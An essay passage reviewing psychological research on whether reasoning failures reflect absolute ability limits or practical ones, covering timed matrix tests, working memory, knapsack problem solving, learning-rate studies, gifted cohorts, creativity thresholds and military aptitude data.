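Many psychologists measure reasoning with a test called Raven's Progressive Matrices. In the advanced version, each problem is a grid of nine spaces with the last one empty, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options. For example, each row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, with the figures getting darker from left to right. If the last row has a pale triangle and a grey circle, the missing figure is a black square. Harder problems combine more rules or use less obvious ones.

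*Matrix Tests* (1940) presents the original 60 problems as a test of how accurately people reason, not how fast. The problems get progressively harder, so a time limit could stop the ablest people before they reached the problems only they could solve. The test's developers compared this to the high jump, where it would make no sense to make jumpers start at the lowest bar and then stop them after a few minutes.

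Testers often set a time limit anyway, because some people will work on the test for over an hour. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2023), in *Responses to Raven matrices*, gave 159 engineering students seven minutes for 12 problems, and 86 of them ran out of time. On average, students got 3.5 problems wrong and left 1.2 unanswered, so most of the lost marks came from mistakes, though haste may have caused some of those mistakes.

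In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, Gonthier (2023) gave 295 French university students the same 18 problems from the advanced version of the test and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had no time limit. Another had 20 minutes, which an earlier study had found to be enough for almost everybody, and the last had 10 minutes, which was enough for fewer than half.

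| | No limit | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Average score out of 18 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Lowest and highest score | 2 and 18 | 1 and 18 | 1 and 15 |
| Average time taken | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |

The 20-minute group scored lower than the untimed group by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.35), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Yet its members finished with half of their time left on average, and together they ran out of time on only four problems. Gonthier found that students under time pressure were less accurate than other students even when both spent the same time on an answer. They were also less confident in their answers and probably checked them less.

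Time pressure therefore lowers scores, but scores in the untimed group were spread about as widely as in the other two. Some untimed students solved every problem, while the lowest score was what you'd expect from random guessing. Time pressure also didn't clearly change how strongly scores depended on working memory or on how much people enjoyed thinking. Different students took the test in each condition, so the experiment didn't measure how any one person's score would change. But in other studies that Gonthier reviews, timed and untimed scores correlate highly, so people rank in roughly the same order with or without a time limit.

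This is evidence against the view that people differ only in speed. A supporter of that view could reply that the students could take as long as they liked but stopped early. The average student stopped after 12 minutes, and nobody took much more than half an hour. The average time per problem rose to 73 seconds by the seventeenth problem and then fell to 45 seconds on the last, which Gonthier interprets as students giving up.

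In the untimed group, students who scored higher also worked for longer (a correlation of 0.51), and most of the extra time went into the hard problems. Scores correlated with enjoyment of thinking (0.39) at least as strongly as with working memory (0.32). Some of the differences in scores may therefore come from persistence and interest, as Deutsch would expect. But persistence probably isn't the whole explanation. After Gonthier controlled for the difficulty of each problem and for differences between students, those in the untimed group were no more likely to be right on problems where they had taken longer.

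Researchers have also measured mental speed separately, though only roughly, by timing people's reactions in tasks that require little reasoning. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023), 200 people pressed a key as soon as a plus sign appeared in one of up to four rectangles. People with faster reactions did better on a timed reasoning test. The correlation was about 0.42, which statistically accounts for about 18% of the differences in reasoning, and it was slightly smaller after correcting for the effect of the time limit. People who react fastest in easy tasks therefore tend to reason well, even though good reasoners often take longer over hard problems.

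A test session is weak evidence of what somebody could do in a year. The untimed students spent about 40 seconds on each problem. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 180,000 times as long. In Solomonoff's arithmetic, each doubling of time covers one more bit of a solution, so a year on a single problem would add about 17 bits and an hour would add six or seven. Nobody has given people a year for one matrix problem, so we don't know how many of the untimed failures were due to absolute limits.

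### How much people can keep in mind

Limited working memory could explain why extra time doesn't help some people. Someone who can keep only three things in mind may never notice a pattern that depends on four, just as an animal that can hold only three items in mind can't recognise the pattern ABAB.

In 1990, the psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell found that people solved fewer problems in Raven's matrices as the number of rules rose. People who did well on the matrices also did well on tasks that require keeping track of several goals, such as the Towers of Hanoi. The psychologists also wrote two programs, one that performed like a typical student and one that performed like the best students. The better program could find more abstract rules and manage more goals at once. The weaker program would not have gained those abilities by running for longer.

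Carpenter and her colleagues concluded that differences in how well people do on the hardest problems might come mainly from working memory. If so, working memory should matter most on the problems with the most rules. But according to *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (2025), newer studies do not consistently find this, and the overall correlation between working memory and matrix scores ranges from high to quite low.

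The psychologist Graeme Halford has studied a related limit, the number of variables people can relate to each other at once. In 2005, Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in women and four in men. The drug's effect depends on sex, so understanding it requires considering both variables together. If the gap between women and men is also larger among old people than among young people, there are three variables to consider. People were less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Halford and colleagues concluded that the limit is about four.

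They chose this task because it is hard to break into parts mentally but easy to break up on paper. With five variables that each have two values, a table of results has 32 numbers. Subtracting them in pairs leaves 16 differences, and subtracting those in pairs leaves eight. After 31 subtractions, a single number remains, which measures how much all five variables depend on one another. No step involves more than two numbers. Someone who does this gets the right answer without picturing the whole relationship, much as anyone can count the edges of a tesseract without picturing one. But they need to know the method, and the limit on working memory might make it harder to invent.

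### Notes, chunks and smaller parts

Writing things down should help if people fail because they forget what they have already worked out. *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* (2017) tested this in a small pilot study. People solved some matrix problems in their heads and others with a sketchpad for recording partial solutions. The researchers expected memory capacity to matter less with the sketchpad, but did not find this. A larger study might find this effect, but the result is a reason to doubt that just writing things down would make people with poor memories reason like people with good ones.

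People can also get around the limit by chunking, which means grouping several items into one unit. The digits 1, 9, 1 and 5 take up four places in memory, but only one for somebody who recognises the year Einstein completed general relativity. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported on a student who practised repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours. He was a keen runner and learned to group the digits as running times. The number of digits he could repeat rose from 7 to 79, but he could still repeat only about six letters, so chunking had got him around the limit for digits without enlarging his memory in general.

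That is encouraging for the person in the library, who needs chunks only in physics and mathematics and has centuries to learn them. A physicist can treat a tensor, which may stand for dozens of numbers, as one object. But somebody first had to notice that those numbers belonged together, and the person can't learn chunks from a library for ideas that nobody has had yet.

Matrix problems may be hard partly because people have to see how to divide them. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, gave 115 children aged 6 to 10 small matrix problems in which they drew the missing figure themselves. The researchers left some problems whole and split others into their separate features. As with MAKER, the solvers did not have to divide the split problems themselves. The children did better on these than on the whole problems, as adults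 had in earlier research, but children with weaker reasoning did not gain more than the others.

Teaching can also change how people approach these tests. Some people work out what the missing figure must look like and then search for it among the options. Others compare the options with the grid and eliminate the ones that look wrong, which can produce a right answer without fully understanding the pattern. According to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (2022), people used the first strategy more often after training in the problems' rules. A low score may therefore partly reflect a poor method, which a person could replace if taught a better one.

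### People solving knapsack problems

It is unclear how much work the problems on intelligence tests require. Computer scientists can measure this for combinatorial problems, where the solver must find the best of many possible combinations. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) used the knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and a weight, and the solver must choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

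A simple rule often works, which is to keep adding the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. But take a knapsack that holds 10 kg and these three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $66 | $11 |
| B | 5 kg | $50 | $10 |
| C | 5 kg | $50 | $10 |

The rule picks A, worth $66, and then nothing else fits. The best choice is B and C, worth $100 together. If the solver puts B in first, the rule then picks C, because A no longer fits. Murawski and Bossaerts measured difficulty by the number of items that a solver has to put in correctly before the rule will find the rest. In this example, that number is one. With 12 items, there are 12 ways to choose one starting item and 495 ways to choose four, so the search grows quickly as that number rises.

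Twenty people aged 18 to 30 tried eight problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. A computer added up the values and weights, and people earned more money the closer they came to the best value. They found the best set in 37% of attempts. Success fell as difficulty rose, from 74% on the easiest problem to 3% on the hardest. Individual success rates ranged from 6% to 56%. Yet the average answer was worth 97.4% of the best possible value.

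*Not so smart?* (2023) found the same decline with difficulty in a later experiment on stimulants that some people take to improve their thinking. The drugs increased people's effort on knapsack problems but lowered its quality.

More time might have been enough to solve every one of these problems. On average, there were 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack until nothing else fitted. At ten seconds each, a patient person could check them all in about four hours and be certain to find the best. The failures were therefore practical limits for anyone who knew how to go through the possibilities systematically. Participants tried only about 14 sets of items per attempt, but they did much better than choosing that many at random, which would have found the best set about 10% of the time.

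But most people stopped before the four minutes were over, and those who spent longer were no more likely to find the best set, although they got slightly closer to its value. In a knapsack experiment described in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, people also rarely used the full five minutes they were allowed. They may have stopped early partly because the computer displayed the value of each set but not whether a better one existed. Of the people who found the best set on their first attempt, 31% failed to find it on their second, which suggests that many hadn't recognised it as the best.

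They also tended to keep early mistakes. When they removed an item, it was usually one they had added recently, and how close they came in the end depended heavily on the first full set they tried. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest making people reconsider their early choices. This would also help a reader who had made the mistake of 1913, if they could be persuaded to doubt that step.

Pooling results would have helped a great deal. Each person examined about 3.6% of the possible sets, but the group covered 42% because their sets overlapped so little. For each of the eight problems, at least one person quickly found the best answer, so the 20 people could have solved them all by comparing totals. Even the most successful person failed in nearly half of their attempts. Pooling would work here because anyone can see which of two totals is larger, whereas physicists in 1913 had no such number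 for comparing rival theories of gravity.

Difficulty for computers also predicts difficulty for people on other kinds of problems. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, compared yes-or-no versions of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesperson problem and 3-SAT. Problems are usually hardest for computers when the constraints are just tight enough to make it unclear whether a solution exists. People were also less accurate on those problems. In the last two tasks, where they could choose when to answer, they spent longer on the harder problems and still did worse.

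The 3-SAT problems had only five switches, which gives 32 possible settings. A person could check them all in under three minutes at five seconds each. The limit was 110 seconds, and people answered after about a minute on average. Their accuracy ranged from 75% to 98%, where guessing would give 50%, even though every one of them could have solved the problems with a pencil, a simple method and a few more minutes.

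Repeated attempts help people up to a point. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space of the Computationally Intractable Traveling Salesman Problem*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let 28 people try the traveller's route problem as many times as they liked, and told them the length of each route. Their routes became shorter from the first attempt to the last, because they tended to keep the good parts of a route and change the bad ones. After many attempts, though, they became worse at telling the good parts from the bad, and Acuña and Parada suggest that the participants had run out of ideas. Even with unlimited attempts, they didn't switch to a systematic search, which would have kept making progress.

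## Whether learning and achievement require a minimum level of ability

The people in these experiments had minutes or hours, while pupils in school have months or years, along with books and teachers. Evidence about how pupils learn is therefore closer to the case of the person in the library.

### Aptitude as the time a person needs

In 1963, the psychologist John Carroll proposed measuring a pupil's aptitude for a task by the time the pupil would need to learn it under ideal teaching. One pupil might need 20 hours for a unit of algebra and another 60. Huitt (2006), in *Overview of Classroom Processes*, writes the model as

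school learning = f(time spent / time needed)

where f is a function that rises with the ratio. A pupil who spends all the time needed learns the whole unit. Time spent depends on opportunity, which is the time the school allows, and on perseverance, which is the time the pupil is willing to work. The smaller of the two limits what the pupil learns. If the pupil who needs 60 hours has 30 hours of lessons but gives up after 20, the ratio is a third, and longer lessons won't raise it. Poor teaching increases the time needed, and Carroll thought it does so most for pupils who have trouble following explanations.

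If everyone can learn each thing schools teach in a finite time, nobody is below a minimum level of ability for any of it. But Carroll's formula also works for a pupil who could never learn algebra, whose time needed is infinite. A teacher can't tell from failed lessons alone whether a pupil is slow or would never learn. In *Fitting A Model of School Learning to Aptitude and Achievement Data*, Carroll (1973) extended the model to several years of schooling and found that it fitted test results well, but a good fit over ordinary school years doesn't show what the slowest pupils could learn in decades.

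Researchers can measure time to learn, at least on short tasks. Gettinger and White (1979), in *Which is the stronger correlate of school learning?*, counted the trials children needed to master single units in six school subjects and also gave them an intelligence test. The number of trials predicted school achievement better than the test did.

The psychologist Benjamin Bloom turned Carroll's idea into a teaching method called mastery learning. A class studies a short unit and takes a test. Pupils who score below a set mark, often 80% or 90%, get more explanation and practice before they move on. Bloom expected that over 90% of pupils could master what schools teach. In 1990, Chen-Lin Kulik, James Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns combined 108 studies and found that such programmes raised exam scores by about half a standard deviation on average, with larger gains for weaker pupils. Much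 ordinary failure at school therefore seems to reflect a practical limit. But the gains may be narrow. In 1987, Robert Slavin had found that the gains from mastery learning almost vanished on standardised tests, which cover more than the units a class has practised.

Bloom also expected slower pupils to speed up once they no longer began each unit with gaps left by the last one. Marshall Arlin looked for this in the early 1980s and found little sign of it.

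### Similar learning rates and different starting points

Educational software records every attempt a student makes, so it allows a much larger test of Bloom's idea. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, used 27 sets of records covering 1.3 million attempts by almost 7,000 students. The courses were in mathematics, science and language, and ranged from late primary school to college. The software corrected mistakes immediately and offered explanations. The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting, and counted how often each student had practised each skill. They then fitted the formula

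ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *T* is the number of earlier attempts at the skill, *a* is the student's starting knowledge and *b* is the learning rate. Both *a* and *b* also depend on the skill. The left-hand side is called the log odds. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger gain than going from 50% to 55%. A student who starts at 65% and gains 0.1 per attempt reaches 80% after eight attempts.

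Students typically started at about 65%, even after a lecture or reading, and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, which the researchers counted as mastery. Where a student started mattered far more than how fast the student improved:

| | Attempts needed at the 25th percentile | Attempts needed at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Students who differ only in starting knowledge | About 13 | About 4 |
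| Students who differ only in learning rate | About 8 | About 7 |

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, studied more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics, using software made by the researchers' employer. The gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from 3.5% to 26% of the average rate, depending on the topic. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports on more than 612,000 interactions with chemistry software at two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on topics that relied heavily on it but improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

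In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects to the conclusion by Koedinger and colleagues that anyone with good conditions and enough practice "will master advanced level calculus". Their formula for learning rate counts what a student learns from the first explanation as prior knowledge. Suppose one student gets 75% right after the lesson and needs three or four attempts to reach 80%, while another gets 55% right and needs 13. The formula gives them learning rates of about 0.08 and 0.09. But they may have known equally little before the lesson, and the first may have learned more from it.

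Skycak, who has taught mathematics, also compares students who learned calculus by the age of about 14. Five in a special school programme did around 4,000 problems each. Two got the top mark of 5 in a national exam, one got 4 and two got 2. A boy whom Skycak tutored for an hour a week did about 400 problems and got a 5. He had already spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak, so the cases aren't strictly comparable, but in Carroll's terms a tenfold difference in practice would be a large difference in aptitude. Nobody knows whether the two who got a 2 would have reached a 5 after another 4,000 problems.

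Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) raise a statistical objection in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. Using the full data from 26 of the 27 sets of records, they almost reproduced the published results. They then refitted the formula to 20 of the sets, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%. One possible reason is that people tend to improve quickly at first and then level off. A straight line through 300 attempts will be fairly flat for both fast and slow learners, which hides a difference in their first ten. Lee and colleagues conclude that the published spread depends heavily on which attempts are included, but they don't claim to have found the true spread.

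A straight line also can't reveal a minimum level. If a student's learning rate is even slightly above zero, the formula predicts that the student will eventually reach 80% and later 99%, even if the student would actually level off at 60%. Some students do keep practising a skill without improving, which Joseph Beck and Yue Gong have called wheel-spinning. In three sets of records from primary-school fractions courses, Lee and colleagues estimated almost no average improvement on skills that students attempted more than ten times. Some of those students may have mastered the skill early, and others may have been stuck.

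The students in all these records were already taking the courses. The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* notes that the research didn't cover children with disabilities, and that the result may hold only for well-designed software. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*, Koedinger stresses that the programs created favourable conditions, in which students answered questions and got immediate feedback. The person in the library could practise existing physics in a similar way, using textbook exercises with answers at the back, but in 1907 no book contained the answers needed to check a new theory of gravity.

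### Achievement within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is a better source on original work. Since the 1970s it has followed people who did exceptionally well on tests as children. By the age of 13 they took the SAT, an American college entrance exam meant for people about four years older. Lubinski and Benbow, in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% for their age, into quarters by score. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have:

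- a doctorate
- a scientific or literary publication
- a patent
- an income in the top 5% for the United States.

This is evidence against a plateau, and Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there isn't one. They think the design of earlier studies made it look as if there was one. If these children had taken the SAT at 17, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, so their scores would not have shown the differences between them. A measure of success as easy as finishing college would also show little difference within such a group. To see the differences, researchers need to give a large sample a hard enough test, then record rare achievements over enough years for people to reach them.

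Educational attainment also rises with ability within the top 1%. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006), in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% in mathematics or verbal reasoning before they were 13. About 52% had earned doctorates by their early thirties, compared with about 26% of earlier participants in the top 1% and about 1% of the general population.

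None of this shows a minimum level. The bottom quarter of the top 1% did far better than the general population. If 26% of the top 1% earn doctorates, those doctorate holders make up about 0.26% of the population. Between 1% and 2% of the population has a doctorate, so at least about three quarters of people with doctorates come from outside the top 1%. Any minimum level of ability needed for a doctorate must therefore be below the top 1%.

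The results also fit the view that people differ only in speed. A faster learner will have more degrees and publications by 35 than a slower one who could eventually catch up. A study that ends in middle age can't separate the two explanations because, like a timed test, it may stop before slower people have finished.

High test scores can also bring opportunities. In the talent searches that identified these children, those who scored well enough could attend summer programmes that covered a full high-school course in three weeks. Lubinski and Benbow think such programmes make later success more likely, so part of the high scorers' advantage may come from the opportunities their scores gave them. Education can't easily explain the whole advantage, because similar differences remained when researchers compared people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing.

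People's choices also matter. Lubinski and colleagues compared their 380 participants with 586 former graduate students from leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. The graduate students were more likely to hold patents (27% against 15%), probably because they had chosen fields where patents are common. The two groups were about equally likely to have permanent or potentially permanent posts at the top 50 universities. Working hours varied widely within both groups. Men in the top 0.01% worked an average of 48 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 11.

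In 2020, Kira McCabe and colleagues studied what separated the most successful people in a larger sample of such graduate students, 714 who had been near the start of their courses in 1992. Twenty-five years later, some had become scientific leaders, such as full professors at research universities or heads of technology companies. The leaders had differed from the others at the start in interests, values and personality. They also preferred to work longer hours, and did.

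Selection can make ability look less important than it is, so this apparent plateau may not mean that motivation is what matters once everybody is able enough. Suppose a graduate school rates applicants from 0 to 10 for ability and for drive, and admits those with a total of at least 14. A student with an ability of 5 gets in only with a drive of 9 or 10, while a student with an ability of 9 can get in with a drive of 5. If success depends on the total, these two kinds of student will do about equally well, and ability will hardly seem to matter in a study of admitted students.

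### Whether creativity needs an IQ of 120

Some psychologists have claimed that high creativity requires an IQ of at least about 120, which about one person in 11 reaches. According to this claim, called the threshold hypothesis, IQ differences above 120 make little or no difference to creativity.

In 2013, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tested the plateau with 297 people. They measured creative potential with tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. Instead of assuming that the change comes at 120, they used a statistical method that searches for the IQ at which the relationship between intelligence and creativity changes. It found these points:

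| Measure of creativity | IQ at which the relationship changes |
|---|---|
| Number of ideas, original or not | About 85 |
| Having two original ideas | About 100 |
| Having many original ideas | About 120 |
| Real creative achievements | None found |

The study supports only part of the threshold hypothesis, though it is often cited as evidence for it. The threshold of 120 depends on how strictly the researchers define creativity. For real achievements, higher intelligence still helped at fairly high levels, as it did in the top 1%.

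Later researchers have failed to find even the plateau in creative potential. In 2020, Selina Weiss and colleagues looked for it in two samples of more than 400 people each, using three statistical methods. They did not find it and recommended abandoning the hypothesis.

A minimum level could exist without a plateau, so it needs a different test. Jan Dul developed one such method, necessary condition analysis, which plots each person as a point on a graph, with intelligence increasing to the right and creativity increasing upwards. If creativity requires intelligence, the top left corner should be empty, because nobody will combine low intelligence with high creativity. The researcher draws a line along the upper edge of the points and works out how much of the graph lies above it. The larger the empty area, the more strongly low intelligence seems to limit creativity. In 2016, Maciej Karwowski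 and colleagues applied this method to eight studies with 12,255 people in total and consistently found the empty corner.

But a corner can be empty even when there is no minimum level, just because few people would be in it anyway. If intelligence and creativity were unrelated, the chance that a person is in the bottom 2% for intelligence and the top 2% for creativity would be 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. A sample of 300 people would contain no such person about 89% of the time. If the two traits instead followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.3, every combination would still be possible, but only about one person in 27,000 would have this one. Even a sample of 12,255 would probably contain nobody who did.

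Researchers can shuffle the creativity scores among the people and redraw the graph to check whether the corner is emptier than expected by chance. Shuffling removes any connection between the two traits, so the test can reject the idea that they are unrelated. It can't distinguish a minimum level from an ordinary correlation, which also empties the corner. To show a minimum level, researchers would need to find fewer highly creative people with low intelligence scores than the correlation predicts.

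### Jobs and military service

Demanding jobs seem to offer a more practical test. In 1945, Thomas and Margaret Harrell published the test scores of white enlisted men in the US Army Air Forces, grouped by their civilian jobs. The test had an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20:

| Civilian job | Average score | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 128 | 94 | 157 |
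| Lawyer | 128 | 96 | 157 |
| Engineer | 127 | 100 | 151 |
| Miner | 91 | 42 | 139 |
| Teamster | 88 | 46 | 145 |

The highest scores are fairly similar across these occupations, but the lowest are not. Some teamsters, who drove wagons or trucks, scored well above the average lawyer, while no lawyer scored anywhere near as low as the lowest teamster. We would expect this pattern if law and accountancy had minimum levels and driving had a much lower one. Even then, the minimum would not be high, since the lowest accountant scored 94 and only about 38% of people score below that.

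Selection by schools and employers could also explain the table. Lawyers and accountants had to complete years of education and pass exams, and many people with low scores never had the chance to try. A profession that rejects everyone below some score will contain nobody below it, whether or not they could have done the work. The lowest score also depends on how many people the researchers tested, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually low score.

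Errors in IQ tests make a real minimum hard to detect. A typical test has a standard deviation of 15, and if its reliability is 0.9, a person's scores vary around their true level with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If accountancy required an IQ of 105, an accountant exactly at that level would still score 95 or lower about once in 60 tests. A large enough survey would therefore find successful accountants who scored below the minimum, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that there wasn't one.

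The best way to test a cut-off is to admit people who fall below it. The US military did this in Project 100,000, which Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara began in 1966. The services took in more than 300,000 men they would previously have rejected, most of them for scoring between the 10th and 30th percentiles on the entrance test, equivalent to an IQ of roughly 81 to 92. About 95% of these men completed basic training, compared with about 98% of other recruits. They were also more likely to have to repeat parts of basic training and to fail technical courses.

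The old cut-off was therefore a choice to avoid the extra help and more frequent failures that came with lower scores, rather than a minimum level for basic training. Some recruits may also have been more able than their scores suggested, because men who wanted to avoid the draft had a reason to do badly on the test. The project left out men below the 10th percentile, as the law required, so it couldn't show whether there was a minimum further down.

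Army researchers also measured how long recruits took to learn particular tasks, which is how Carroll's model defines aptitude. In 1969, Wayne Fox, John Taylor and John Caylor reported that recruits with low aptitude typically needed two to four times as much training time as those with high aptitude, on tasks that ranged from assembling a rifle to plotting positions on a map. On tasks like these, where an instructor already knows every step, lower ability mostly means that learning takes longer.

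Many people achieve each of the outcomes in these studies, from passing basic training to getting a patent, so researchers can compare the scores of those who succeed with those who don't. They can't make this comparison for a problem that no human has solved. The discovery of general relativity is almost as hard to study, because the only people who would count as successes are Einstein and perhaps a few who came close, and Einstein isn't known to have taken an IQ test.
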